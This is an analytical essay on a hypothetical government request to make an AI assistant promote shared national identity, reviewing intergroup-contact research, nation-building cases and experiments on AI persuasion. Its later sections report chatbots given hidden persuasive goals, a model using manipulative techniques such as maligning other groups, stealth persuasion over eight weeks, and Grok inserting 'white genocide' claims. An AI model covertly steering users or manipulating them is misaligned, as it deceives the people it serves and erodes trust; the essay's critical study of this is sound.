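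The second study was a survey of Arabs in Israel. Those with more Jewish friends had better attitudes toward Jews and saw them as fairer, and those who saw them as fairer tended to support social change less. Dovidio reports a similar pattern among Muslims in India. These links were modest, with no path coefficient above 0.39 in either country. A survey also can't show which came first, since someone who already thinks Jews are fair may find it easier to make Jewish friends.

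The assistant would be doing something closer to the study in *Understanding how common ingroup identity undermines collective action among disadvantaged-group members*, in which Ufkes, Calcagno and colleagues emphasized a common American identity, a racial or ethnic identity, or both to members of American minorities. Emphasizing only the common identity left people less angry about their group's disadvantage and less convinced that acting together would change it. Both changes were associated with less willingness to act. Emphasizing both identities did not have this effect.

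The majority can also overlook injustice. Banfield and Dovidio (2013) had White Americans read about a Black applicant who was turned down for a job. When the discrimination was subtle, a reminder of common American identity made readers less likely to notice it and less willing to protest. When it was blatant, the reminder made them somewhat more likely to do both. A shared identity might therefore lead majority citizens to protest a massacre but leave them less alert to a landlord who turns away minority applicants by claiming the flat has just been let.

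### How strong the sedative is

Pooled evidence only weakly supports the fairly confident view, based on these experiments, that harmony makes disadvantaged people less likely to challenge injustice. *Meta-Analysis of the “Ironic” Effects of Intergroup Contact* (Reimer and Sengupta, 2022) combined 98 studies of 213,085 people from disadvantaged groups. People who had more contact with the advantaged group perceived slightly less injustice (r = −0.07). They also supported policies to help their own group slightly less (r = −0.07) and engaged in slightly less collective action (r = −0.06), though the range of uncertainty for this last result included zero.

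A correlation of −0.07 means contact accounts for about 0.5% of the variation in how much injustice people perceive. Reimer and Sengupta also estimate that between 25% and 36% of studies, depending on the outcome, would find an association in the opposite direction. Of the 140 samples, 126 came from one-time surveys and only two from experiments.

Good contact may not explain even the small average association. People who have many good experiences with the majority tend to have fewer bad ones, and bad ones push people to protest. When Reimer and Sengupta took bad experiences into account, good contact was no longer associated with any of the three outcomes. So people with friends in the majority may protest less because they are insulted less, rather than because friendship makes them less willing to protest.

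Some contact seems to sharpen the sense of injustice. Reimer and Sengupta cite a 2002 study by Poore and colleagues, in which Inuit with more exposure to non-Indigenous Canadians perceived more discrimination against their group than Inuit living in relative isolation. That makes sense if people need to see how others live to know that they have less. *Fostering Solidarity Among Ethnic Minority Groups* reports that minority members who had more positive contact with other minorities felt more strongly about injustice and were more willing to work in solidarity.

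Advantaged groups can also respond well to a dual identity. In *Support for Social Change Among Members of Advantaged Groups*, Frisch, Sebben and colleagues (2022) analyzed a survey of 2,304 people in 12 countries. Those who thought of their society in terms of a dual identity were more supportive of equality. The dual identity may make people more egalitarian, but egalitarian people may also be more likely to think this way.

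The pooled studies are reassuring about friendship, but the invented government's assistant would be offering a message. A minority woman who makes friends in the majority also sees their schools, their flats and the job offers they get, none of which she would see through an assistant that keeps saying "we". The experiments closest to the proposal are still those by Saguy and by Ufkes, which suggest that it would silence complaints. They are few, and we don't know how long the effect lasts outside a laboratory.

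### Negative and positive peace

Whether sedation counts against the proposal depends on what peace means. The sociologist Johan Galtung, a founder of peace research, distinguished negative peace, the absence of violence, from positive peace, which also requires just relations. Martin Luther King Jr. made a similar contrast in his 1963 letter from Birmingham jail, criticizing white moderates for preferring the absence of tension to the presence of justice.

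A policy can silence complaints without raising hostility. Suppose that before the assistant changes, the invented country has ten communal attacks a month, and minority citizens file 1,000 complaints a month about unfair hiring. A year later, there are five attacks and 600 complaints a month. By the standard of negative peace, the policy has worked, and an official might present the drop of 400 complaints as a further benefit.

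By the standard of positive peace, nobody can tell yet, because employers may have become fairer or minority applicants may have stopped complaining. One way to find out is to send employers matched applications that differ only in whether the name sounds majority or minority. If minority names still get half as many replies, the 400 complaints count against the policy, because people still face discrimination and the state no longer hears about it. If complaints had risen to 1,400 while employers stayed the same, that might even be a good sign, since people who expect fair treatment have more reason to object when they don't get it.

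Reimer and Sengupta count petitions, protests and violence alike as collective action, as long as the aim is to improve the group's position. In their data, people who perceive more injustice engage in more collective action (r = 0.31). A message that dulls the sense of injustice might therefore reduce petitions as well as riots. Someone who wants only negative peace can accept that, but it would undermine positive peace by removing the main peaceful way a minority can change how it is treated.

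There is a serious case for putting negative peace first. The people killed in the market will not benefit from fair hiring, and it is very hard to reform anything while neighbors are burning each other's shops. I would therefore count a fall in violence as a benefit even if nothing else improves. This argument doesn't extend to a fall in complaints, which I would count as a benefit only once there is evidence that treatment has improved.

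### What an assessor can check in advance

Much of the danger should be visible before anyone changes the assistant. The cheapest check is a survey of how strongly people identify with their own group and with the nation, using questions like those of Stone and Crisp, such as whether membership is an important part of who they are. The people to worry about are those who identify strongly with their group but weakly with the nation. A national average would hide them, and the policy's average effect could hide harm to them, so the net effect on them should be calculated separately.

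Majority members who identify strongly with their group deserve particular attention. In *Multiple Categorization and Intergroup Bias*, Grigoryan, Cohrs and colleagues (2022) had 1,281 people in Australia, Armenia, Brazil and India judge others who differed in age, religion, income and several other ways. Identifying with a group predicted stronger bias mainly when people in a higher-status group judged people in a lower-status one.

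The same survey can test for projection. Wenzel and colleagues calculate how far a subgroup's trait profile lies from the wider group's by squaring the difference on each trait, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Suppose majority respondents rate the nation 6, 5 and 6 on three traits, their own group 6, 5 and 5, and the minority 3, 4 and 2. The majority is then 1 point from the nation and the minority about 5.1 points (the square root of 9 + 1 + 16). If minority respondents put the two groups at similar distances, the two sides disagree about how closely each group matches the nation, and an appeal to the nation is likely to mean something different to each.

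An assessor should also ask who people will think is behind an appeal to shared identity. In *Responses to Endorsement of Commonality by Ingroup and Outgroup Members*, Gómez, Dovidio and colleagues (2013) told some Spaniards that other Spaniards saw Eastern European immigrants and Spaniards as fellow Europeans, and told others that the immigrants saw both groups this way. The first message made people more positive toward immigrants, and the second made them less positive. If minority users know that a government drawn mostly from the majority requested the change, they may see the appeal as coming from the other group. State campaigns of this kind have met with backlash.

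A recent attack is itself a warning sign. Dovidio's lecture includes a survey in which White and minority students answered the same questions about university policy three times in one academic year. The gap between White students' preference for one-group policies and minority students' preference for dual-identity ones widened after a series of racist incidents and narrowed as tension fell. The government is making its request the morning after an attack, when the two groups probably disagree most about what kind of shared identity they would accept.

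The government's plans for hiring, housing and land also matter. If it plans to do nothing, the assistant will raise expectations that nobody intends to meet, much as in the credit experiment, where the groups that talked about what they had in common then got no fairer a share.

The most direct check, which needs no survey, is for testers to write to the modified assistant as a tenant from a minority group who wants help with a complaint against a landlord from the majority. Saguy and her colleagues recommend conversations that cover both what groups share and the unjust inequalities between them, so the assistant could mention the tenant's rights as a citizen and still write a strong complaint. If it writes a weaker complaint than it did before the change, or suggests that she first consider how much she and the landlord have in common, the company should not release the modified version.

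## Learning from states that remade group identities

For well over a century, states have tried to change how whole populations see themselves, mostly through schools and armies and later through radio. These efforts are closer to the proposal than any laboratory game because they reached millions of people and lasted for years. But no state has randomly assigned its citizens to different identity policies, so researchers rely on accidents of geography and law that come close to random assignment.

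### Rwanda's radio and its mountains

In 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda murdered more than 70% of the country's Tutsi minority in about a hundred days. A Tutsi-led rebel army ended the genocide and took power. Under Paul Kagame, the new government has promoted a single Rwandan identity. A senior official summed it up as "we are no longer Hutu, Tutsi or Twa" (the Twa are a third, much smaller group).

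Radio Rwanda, the state broadcaster, spreads this message, but mountains block its signal in many places. In *Erasing Ethnicity?*, Blouin and Mukand (2019) used the terrain and the position of the transmitters to work out which villages could receive the station, then compared villages in the same district with and without reception. If the hills between a village and a transmitter are otherwise unrelated to how Hutu and Tutsi get along there, any difference in attitudes should come from the broadcasts.

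In 2013 and 2014, 438 Rwandan farmers from 52 villages took part in a survey and games. The researchers could not ask about ethnicity, so they asked whether each farmer was eligible for a fund for genocide survivors. In practice only Tutsi can claim from the fund, so the state was still using the categories Hutu and Tutsi to hand out aid even though it wanted people to forget them.

One task looked like a memory test. An interviewer showed each farmer photographs of four Hutu and four Tutsi men and read out a neutral remark about each, such as that he liked long walks. A few minutes later, the farmer had to match the remarks to the faces. The researchers studied the mistakes because someone who mentally sorts people by ethnicity tends to confuse one Tutsi with another. About 86% of mistakes were within an ethnic group in villages without the radio, and the share was 10 to 13 percentage points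 lower in villages with it.

The farmers also picked five strangers they would like to work with face to face. In villages without the radio, 42% of the people they picked were from the other ethnic group. The share was about 16 percentage points higher in villages with the radio.

Finally, the farmers played a trust game. The first player received 600 francs, roughly a day's wage, and could send some of it to a partner. The researchers doubled the amount sent, and the partner decided how much to return, so sending a lot was profitable only if the partner was trustworthy. When the choice was private and the partner came from the other group, farmers in radio villages sent about 47% more than other farmers. They didn't send more to partners from their own group, so the radio doesn't seem to have made them more trusting in general.

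Across the different measures, the effects run from about 0.35 to 1.13 standard deviations, many times the 0.08 that Lowe found for contact programs.

### Whether the change was cosmetic

Rwandans have good reason to hide ethnic resentment. A law against "genocide ideology" covers vague offenses such as mocking or stirring up ill feeling, and the ruling party has informants in the villages. According to Blouin and Mukand, people whom officials suspect of ethnic prejudice can lose access to local cooperatives or go to jail. Susan Thomson, a critic of the government's program, has called the visible harmony "ritualized dissimulation".

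To test whether the radio had only taught people to pretend better, Blouin and Mukand had some farmers play the trust game in public, with their choices written on a board. If it had, its effect should have appeared mainly in the public games, but it appeared only in the private ones. In villages without the radio, people sent over 25% more when others could see, while in radio villages public and private offers were about the same. It looks as though the farmers without the radio were pretending in public and those with it had less need to.

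This is a clever test, but only 92 farmers played the private game with a partner from the other group. In the raw averages, farmers in radio villages sent less to both kinds of partner. The higher offers to the other group appear only after the researchers adjust for factors such as district and distance to towns and transmitters. The adjustment makes sense because the hills give a fair comparison only between nearby villages, but it makes the result more fragile.

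The games were also only relatively private, because an interviewer ran each one, the government had approved the study, and a local political representative had supplied the list of possible participants. Blouin and Mukand concede that people in radio villages may have judged the risk of exposure differently.

The memory test is the best evidence of a real change, because the farmers had no way of knowing it was about ethnicity. But even in radio villages, roughly three-quarters of the mistakes were within an ethnic group, compared with the 42% expected from random guessing. So the radio seems to have made ethnicity less salient, the mildest of the four changes "favor" could mean, while leaving most of the ethnic sorting in place.

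Listeners and non-listeners also lived under the same speech laws and did the same compulsory community work every month. The study therefore measures what radio adds to a coercive program, and we can't infer from it what radio would do without one. Blouin and Mukand acknowledge that it also doesn't show how long the improvement would last under another government.

A second Rwandan radio study found different changes in listeners. The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2009) used *New Dawn*, a soap opera in which two neighboring communities fall into conflict and a young couple love each other across the divide. She randomly assigned about a dozen communities to hear either this or a soap opera about health. Groups met to listen once a month for a year.

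At the end, the *New Dawn* listeners had a different sense of what people around them accepted, for example on marriage between groups and open disagreement, though their personal beliefs had hardly changed. Their behavior had changed too. When the researchers gave each group a stereo and tapes to share, the health listeners tended to let a local official take charge of them, while the *New Dawn* listeners argued more and were readier to look after them together.

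Paluck's study has the advantage of random assignment, and it suggests that people can start treating each other better without first changing their beliefs. That fits Siegel and Badaan's guess about why endorsed messages reduced sectarian slurs. It could also explain some of the Radio Rwanda results. A farmer might pick a partner from the other group because the radio has convinced him that everyone now does. If so, the change in behavior would be real, but it would depend on people continuing to believe their neighbors act this way.

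### Banning German in American schools

Before the First World War, German Americans had a large network of their own schools, and some public schools in cities such as Cincinnati taught in German for half the day. After the United States entered the war in 1917, mobs attacked German Americans and states began restricting their language. Twenty-three states had restricted foreign languages in elementary schools, including private ones, by 1923.

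In *Backlash*, Fouka (2016) studied what became of the children. She concentrated on Ohio and Indiana, the only states whose laws singled out German, and on their neighbors Michigan and Kentucky, which passed no language laws. In each state she compared people who were at school during the ban years with people who had already left, then checked whether the gap between them was different in the states with a ban. Comparing age groups removes lasting differences between the states, and comparing states removes changes that affected young German Americans everywhere, such as the war.

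Among the children of German immigrants, those affected by the ban were 7 to 9 percentage points less likely to volunteer for the US Army in the Second World War and 6 to 9 points more likely to marry within their ethnic group. They also gave their own children more distinctively German names, a shift Fouka compares in size to choosing Adelbert instead of Ted.

The backlash was strongest where German identity was already strong. It was larger in counties with more Lutherans, whose church promoted schooling in German, and in counties where Germans were a smaller share of the population, perhaps because parents there could not count on neighbors to pass on the culture and worked harder at it. Among people with only one German parent, the effect was weaker or even reversed. This matches the experiments on distinctiveness threat, in which people who identified strongly with their group reacted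 most negatively, but here the reaction lasted for decades.

Fouka finds no clear average effect on assimilation, because the two reactions partly cancel. Suppose something similar happened in the invented country. The share willing to serve in the national army falls by 8 percentage points among the minority's one million strong identifiers and rises by 4 points among its other two million members. The first group would have 80,000 fewer willing recruits and the second 80,000 more, so a national survey would show no change, even though the people most likely to rebel had become less willing to serve.

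States with a ban may also have been more hostile to Germans in other ways, which could explain the study's result. Fouka replies that, according to historians, the campaigns against German were about equally intense across most of the Midwest, and their success often depended on local education commissioners. Less schooling does not explain the result, since the affected children stayed in school at least as long as others. Still, the comparison covers only four states, and anything else that happened to young Germans in Ohio and Indiana but not across the border would look like an effect of the ban.

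The economists Sirus Dehdari and Kai Gehring found an even longer-lasting reaction in Alsace and Lorraine. Germany annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine in 1871, drawing a new border through an area whose people had much in common. The annexed part went back to France in 1918, to Germany in 1940 and to France again in 1945, and both states tried to stamp out the other's influence there. Dehdari and Gehring compared places close to the old border and found that, generations later, people on the annexed side had a stronger regional identity and wanted more regional autonomy. Decades of pressure to become German or French seem to have made them more attached to their region. The annexed area also kept some local laws, which may have helped to keep that attachment alive.

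### Where schools succeeded or changed little

France had more success with its own peasants. In *Peasants into Frenchmen* (1976), the historian Eugen Weber cites an official 1863 survey in which about a quarter of the population lived in places where people spoke no French. By 1914, most people in the countryside could speak it and thought of themselves as French. Teachers contributed by punishing children who spoke Breton or another local language, sometimes by making them carry a token of shame. Weber gives much of the credit to roads, railways, military service and jobs, which gave families a reason to want their children to learn French.

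Catalonia shows that schools can also strengthen a regional identity against a national one. Francisco Franco's dictatorship kept Catalan out of Spanish schools for decades, but Catalan identity survived. After his death, schools in Catalonia began to teach in Catalan. Irma Clots-Figueras and Paolo Masella (2013) found that people who had more of their schooling in Catalan felt more Catalan, including those whose parents had no Catalan roots. Fouka notes that they were also more likely to vote for Catalanist parties, and that because Catalan was the majority's language there, teaching in it is a different policy from forbidding a minority's language.

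Adriana Lleras-Muney and Allison Shertzer studied early 20th-century American laws that required schools to teach in English, and found only a modest improvement in literacy among some foreign-born children. Their result doesn't conflict with Fouka's, because they measured things like schooling, work and language skills, and a law that teaches children little English can still make them resentful.

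### What separates the outcomes

Coercion can't fully explain why some of these policies worked better than others. French teachers humiliated children for speaking Breton, and the policy mostly worked. Rwanda is more coercive than Ohio ever was, yet the farmers there showed more trust. What the state takes away may matter more. The American bans extended to private schools that German Americans had built, whereas many French villages had little schooling of any kind to lose.

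There is better evidence that the strength of the existing identity matters, because Fouka could compare people under the same law. German Americans had churches, newspapers and schools that sustained their identity. Most French peasants were attached to a village or district and had few such institutions. The minority in the invented country probably has its own clergy, press and memories of past wrongs, which would make it more like the German Americans.

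Sharing in power probably matters too, though none of these studies tests it directly. French peasants could get jobs in the post office or on the railways, and the men could vote. German Americans, by contrast, were learning patriotism from neighbors who had recently threatened to tar and feather them. Rwanda is an odd case because its Tutsi-led government is asking a Hutu majority to stop thinking in ethnic terms, which also makes it harder to complain about which group holds office. Blouin and Mukand cite theoretical work suggesting that autocrats from a minority group may pursue the most aggressive nation-building.

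France took several decades to remake group identities, and it kept building roads and railways throughout. But the reaction in Alsace and Lorraine also lasted for decades, so waiting will not fix resentment that the policy itself is causing.

Apart from the Rwandan studies, this research hardly measures hostility. People can speak French and still dislike their neighbors, and a woman who marries within her group may get along well with people outside it. None of these studies shows that remaking identities reduced killing, which is what the government in the invented case wants.

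### China's law on ethnic unity

China is now attempting something similar on a much larger scale. Its ethnic minorities number more than 125 million, about 9% of the population, according to Xinhua's *China's law on ethnic affairs takes effect* (2026). The national legislature adopted the Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress on March 12, 2026, and it took effect on July 1. Wei (2026) presents the final text alongside two earlier drafts in *Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress*.

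The law's wording has elements of a dual identity but leans toward a single one. Article 6 commits the state to increasing what the groups have in common while respecting and tolerating their differences. Other articles forbid ethnic discrimination and protect the study and use of minority languages. But Article 15 makes the national language the basic language of teaching, a provision added after the first draft, and requires bilingual public signs to give the national language prominence. Article 20 obliges parents to teach their children to love the Communist Party and the Chinese nation, and forbids them to instill ideas that harm ethnic unity. Under Article 63, people and organizations outside China can face legal liability for undermining ethnic unity.

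Two provisions come close to the proposal. Article 31 supports the use of AI and other technology for exchanges between ethnic groups, and encourages online companies to spread material that shows the unity of the Chinese nation. Article 19 requires online service providers to help publicize the sense of a single national community. Neither article specifies how an AI assistant should word its answers. But if regulators count assistants among those services, a Chinese company could be legally required to do what the company in the invented case is only asked to do.

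The government denies that the law is meant to assimilate anyone. Xinhua's *Unity doesn't mean uniformity* (2026) presents the law as a balance between a common language and minority cultures, and cites experts who consider it broadly consistent with international human rights law. In *China’s ‘ethnic unity and progress promotion’ law* (2026), a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington told RFA that all ethnic groups in China are equal and that Article 63 targets separatism and other unlawful acts.

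Critics read the law differently. Amnesty International's *New ‘ethnic unity’ law set to entrench assimilation of minority groups* (2026) predicts that it will further institutionalize forced assimilation and could further criminalize promoting a minority language. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, warned that the law could further erode cultural, linguistic and religious rights in Tibet, Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia, according to ANI's *UNHRC commissioner warns China's ethnic unity law threatens minority identities* (2026). Eight UN special rapporteurs have also raised concerns, as Cheng (2026) notes in *China’s Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress and Extraterritorial Jurisdiction*. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch said in the Manila Bulletin's *China adopts an ethnic unity law that critics say will cement assimilation* (2026) that a truly inclusive model would let children speak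 two languages.

After five months, it is too early to know how the law will affect relations between the groups. The earlier cases give grounds for concern, because Tibetans and Uyghurs have strong identities with their own languages and religious institutions, and the law backs its message with penalties. Those penalties will also make its effects hard to measure, as in Rwanda, because when criticizing ethnic policy is dangerous, people may tell surveyors that relations are good out of fear.

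### What carries over to an AI assistant

The Rwandan results suggest that an everyday source of information can make ethnicity less salient, and many people now use an assistant more often than a radio. But Radio Rwanda had little competition. Private stations censored themselves and mostly broadcast entertainment, and in a follow-up survey 153 of 154 participants considered the state station credible. Blouin and Mukand suspect that attitudes are easier to change where people have no real choice of media. In the invented country, users who distrust the assistant can ask a cousin, read a community newspaper or switch to another assistant, and people who identify strongly with their group are the most likely to do so.

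Paluck's result may transfer less well to AI assistants than it first appears. Her listeners sat together and heard each other laugh and object, so each learned how the others reacted. Conversations with an assistant are private, so a user who reads that most people oppose revenge attacks has only the assistant's word for it and can't see whether the neighbors are reading the same thing. Announcing the change, rather than making it secretly, would help a little, since everyone would at least know that others were getting the message.

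An assistant's talk of "us" is much milder than banning German in schools, because it takes nothing away from anyone. The assistant gets closer to a ban if it answers in the national language when a user writes in the minority's, or steers a student away from the minority's account of the country's founding. The company can and should rule out both, because Fouka's evidence suggests that such measures can turn a group's most committed members further against the nation. Even talking about "us" could set off distinctiveness threat.

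A company can undo a software change overnight, which is one clear advantage over schools, but it may not know that it needs to. The children in Ohio and Indiana lost their German lessons around 1919, and the damage Fouka measured appeared in whom they married, what they named their children and whether they volunteered for the army more than twenty years later.

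## Estimating how far AI systems can shift identities

Unlike a radio broadcast, a chatbot can respond to what each person says. Jeboda and colleagues tested whether such responses can change how people divide "us" from "them". As far as they know, theirs was the first such test, so an estimate for the invented country has to start with it.

### Five rounds with GPT-4o

Their participants were 658 White Americans who were not of Latin American descent, and the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. Each person first wrote a sentence or two about how immigrants from Latin America and other Americans could best live together. The chatbot replied, and the conversation went on for five rounds. The researchers randomly assigned the hidden instructions, called a system prompt, that shaped the conversation's content.

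All three prompts about identity told the chatbot to find out the person's view, argue for the assigned one and reinforce any movement toward it. They also told it to write about 150 words at a time, rely on arguments rather than emotional appeals, and bring up something new in every round.

In the common-identity version, the chatbot tried to encourage a one-group identity by stressing that immigrants and other residents share a place, problems and a future. It used phrases such as "our society" and played down differences. In the dual-identity version, it presented being American and being Latin American as compatible and equally important. In the separate-identity version, it emphasized language barriers, conflicting values and the difficulties of living together. In a control version, it changed the subject to technology in everyday life.

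Afterward, participants rated statements such as "I see immigrants from Latin America as a separate group from Americans." They also rated the value of diversity and how likely they were to help immigrants in the next six months by giving things or taking action, such as signing a petition. Finally, they could leave an email address with up to three organizations that help immigrants.

The table gives each condition's difference from the control group as an effect size (d). Bold figures are statistically significant.

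| Outcome | Common identity | Dual identity | Separate identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing immigrants as a separate group | **−0.32** | **−0.29** | −0.04 |
| Seeing them as both American and a distinct group | 0.07 | **0.39** | 0.10 |
| Seeing everyone as one group | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Valuing diversity | 0.21 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Willingness to give | 0.12 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Willingness to act | **0.24** | 0.05 | 0.04 |
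| Email sign-ups | 0.05 | 0.06 | −0.13 |

Effect sizes are safer to use here than raw scores. The paper gives the range of answers about categories as 1 to 5 but reports an average of 5.23 in one condition, so the printed range must be wrong.

Both inclusive conversations made people less inclined to see the immigrants as a separate group. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.3 standard deviations means the average person in these conditions saw the groups as less separate than about 62% of the control group did. The one-group measure hardly changed, even after the conversation designed to change it, but that estimate is imprecise and is consistent with a true effect of about 0.3.

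Sign-ups did not detectably change, but people signed up for an average of only 0.26 of the three organizations, and small effects on such a rare behavior are hard to detect. The common-identity conversation made people say they were more willing to act, but the overall test across the four conditions showed no reliable difference on that measure. People who saw the groups as less separate were also more willing to act, but this is only a correlation, and it was no longer significant when the researchers applied a stricter rule about whom to include.

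The conversations changed how people categorized immigrants but seem to have had little effect on how people treated them. The researchers measured helping rather than hostility.

### The divisive condition

The separate-identity conversations had no detectable effect on any outcome in the table. Any increase in seeing the groups as separate was probably below 0.17 SD, which is smaller than the opposite shift that the inclusive conversations produced. This is mildly reassuring, because someone could use the same technology to set groups against each other.

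This doesn't show that AI is better at uniting people than at dividing them. Jeboda and colleagues compared the wording of the conversations and found that shared American identity was about as prominent a theme in the divisive ones as in the common-identity ones, which may have diluted the divisive message. The prompt also steered the chatbot away from emotional appeals, whereas people who stir up hatred rarely rely only on reasoned arguments about issues such as language barriers. Participants were also already hearing a lot of hostile rhetoric about immigration from politicians, so one more conversation may have added little.

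Other experiments show that models can talk people out of a sympathetic view. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. In one of their two studies, the models argued against whatever the participant already believed. Among participants who supported a higher minimum wage, or lower college tuition for immigrants without legal status, the models' arguments cut support by about 8 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model.

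### Reasons to discount the result

The most serious problem with the identity experiment is who remained in the analysis. After the conversation, participants were asked what the chatbot had mainly talked about. In the common-identity condition, 65.2% chose the wrong answer, including 30.4% who thought it had argued for dual identities. Two coders who did not know the assigned conditions classified 97.6% of these conversations correctly, so the chatbot had followed its instructions. The researchers had planned to exclude everyone who answered wrongly, but they made an exception for participants who had mistaken a common identity for a dual one.

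That still removed 34.8% of the common-identity group and 25.4% of the dual-identity group, but only 2% of the control group. People who missed the point of a conversation were probably also less affected by it, so excluding them makes the conversations look more effective. If the excluded people didn't change at all, and were otherwise like everyone else, the effect on how separate people saw the groups would shrink from about 0.3 to about 0.2.

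If people hear "our society" as leaving room for both identities, an assistant that talks this way may cause less distinctiveness threat than the experiments on merging groups suggest. But this confusion also means that the study barely tested a pure one-group message, since only about 70 people would have remained in that condition under the original rule.

Everyone in the experiment belonged to the majority, so the results can't show whether minority users would feel threatened or would complain less about unfair treatment. The researchers also didn't ask how strongly participants identified as White, although earlier experiments suggest that strong identifiers are the most likely to react badly. Political views made no detectable difference. Discomfort with uncertainty was the only trait that clearly mattered. People who disliked uncertain situations took up the dual identity more readily,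 while those who didn't mind them moved slightly away from it. The researchers had predicted the opposite and regard this result as tentative.

Most participants brought up immigrants' legal status, which the chatbot's arguments did not address. The minority in the invented country are citizens, so legal status would be less of an obstacle there, but last night's attack on the market would probably be a larger one.

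### What makes a model persuasive

GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might do better. In the second study by Chen and colleagues, which used models from late 2025, the strongest model was about 1.6 times as persuasive as the weakest. That difference is meaningful, but it would not make a small effect large.

Their first study also compared chatbots with a real campaign advertisement. Some participants talked with one of four models about tuition for immigrants without legal status, and others watched a 30- to 60-second video of a person arguing for lower tuition. The conversations raised support by 20.3 percentage points and the video by 13.5. The chatbots had an advantage because they typically wrote more than 600 words, far more than anyone can say in a minute. But advertisers can show a video to people who would never agree to a long conversation.

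Much of AI's advantage over human persuaders seems to come from the quantity of argument it produces. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with a range of human persuaders, including world-champion debaters. On a 100-point scale of agreement, AI moved people by about 14 points and the debaters by 8.3, or 9.7 after they had practiced against the AI. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its advantage disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Inaccurate claims seemed to persuade people about as well as accurate ones.

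An assistant in everyday use would rarely have this advantage, because a user who wants help with a wedding speech will not read 37 claims about national unity.

However, Chen and colleagues found that instructing a model to rely on information increased the effect of Claude and Grok but nearly halved that of GPT-5, from 20.4 to 11.0 points. Opinions did not change more in conversations with many sources and figures, but they did change more in conversations where the model suggested a concrete action. The latter finding may be because models suggest actions such as signing a petition mainly to people who already seem convinced.

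In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), chatting with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it. A phrase in an essay draft is more like the short message than the conversation. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues, and those by GPT-4 changed attitudes no more than neutral texts did. But a small open model became more persuasive, by 0.30 standard deviations, after the researchers trained it on persuasive arguments. The company in the invented case could train its assistant the same way, and the effect of instructions alone would then be a poor guide to what the assistant can achieve.

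The company cannot rely on a general persuasion test to learn how persuasive its model will be about identity. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine automated persuasion tests on the same fifteen models. The rankings from the eight reliable tests agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.25. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another. The rankings differed partly because some models refuse certain tasks, especially manipulative ones. None of the tests concerned group identity, so an assessor would have to test for that directly.

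### Manipulating more without persuading more

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an assistant is more effective if it plays on fear or guilt. The research, conducted at Google DeepMind, included nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them toward one option. One version of the prompt told the model to use manipulative techniques. The other left out that instruction and told the model not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read cards with one-sided arguments.

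In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative technique when it had the explicit instruction, compared with 8.8% without it. Both versions changed more people's views on policy than the cards did, but the researchers detected no difference between the two. In the other subjects, the instruction made the model more persuasive on a few measures, such as getting people to switch to a different supplement, but manipulating more often did not reliably persuade more people.

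The company could therefore forbid such techniques without losing much of the effect. But it would have to check the replies, because a hidden goal alone led to manipulation in about one in eleven. Whether hiding the goal is itself manipulative is a separate question.

Maligning another group was one of the most common techniques, and conversations that included it tended to produce more belief change. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. These are only correlations, but they suggest one danger of the proposal is that a model instructed to unite a country might do so by turning its citizens against foreigners.

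Participants in India also responded differently from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Most research on AI persuasion comes from Britain and the United States, and neither is much like a place where neighbors have recently attacked each other.

Even without the government's request, the assistant would not be neutral. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated thousands of everyday conversations with five models that had not been asked to persuade. All but three of the 7,657 replies examined contained some persuasive technique, usually a logical argument or a particular framing. The study defines persuasion broadly and did not measure whether anyone would change their mind. Still, an assistant explaining the attack on the market has to choose how to describe the attackers and the victims, for example as "two communities" or as "fellow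 citizens", and neither description is neutral.

### From a set conversation to everyday use

Jeboda and her coauthors asked their questions immediately after the conversation, when effects are usually largest. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants after five to ten months and found that an effect of 12.9 points had fallen to 1.9. In another of their experiments, AI persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity, but about four and a half months later the persuasion had no detectable effect on a new decision to give.

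If shifts in identity fade in the same way, a shift of 0.3 SD would fall to about 0.12 SD after one month and 0.04 SD after ten months. They might not, because people constantly hear about nations and ethnic groups, and each reminder could revive the shift or undo it.

A larger difficulty is that nearly all these experiments pay people to discuss an assigned topic. The assistant in the invented country would have to work its message into conversations that people start for other reasons. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, come closest to testing this. They built an assistant, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for another eight. They secretly instructed one version to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment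 from the state to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used an ordinary assistant and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued with them about basic income.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, these shifts amounted to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

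The main reason was that the assistant had few openings to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the topic, although the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy. Even among people who encountered it because of the hidden instructions, the estimated effect was only 0.068 SD.

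Users also rated the assistant as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company could push harder, but users would be more likely to notice. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about baseball, and people spotted it quickly. An assistant that put national unity into every wedding speech would be about as easy to spot.

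### A range for the invented country

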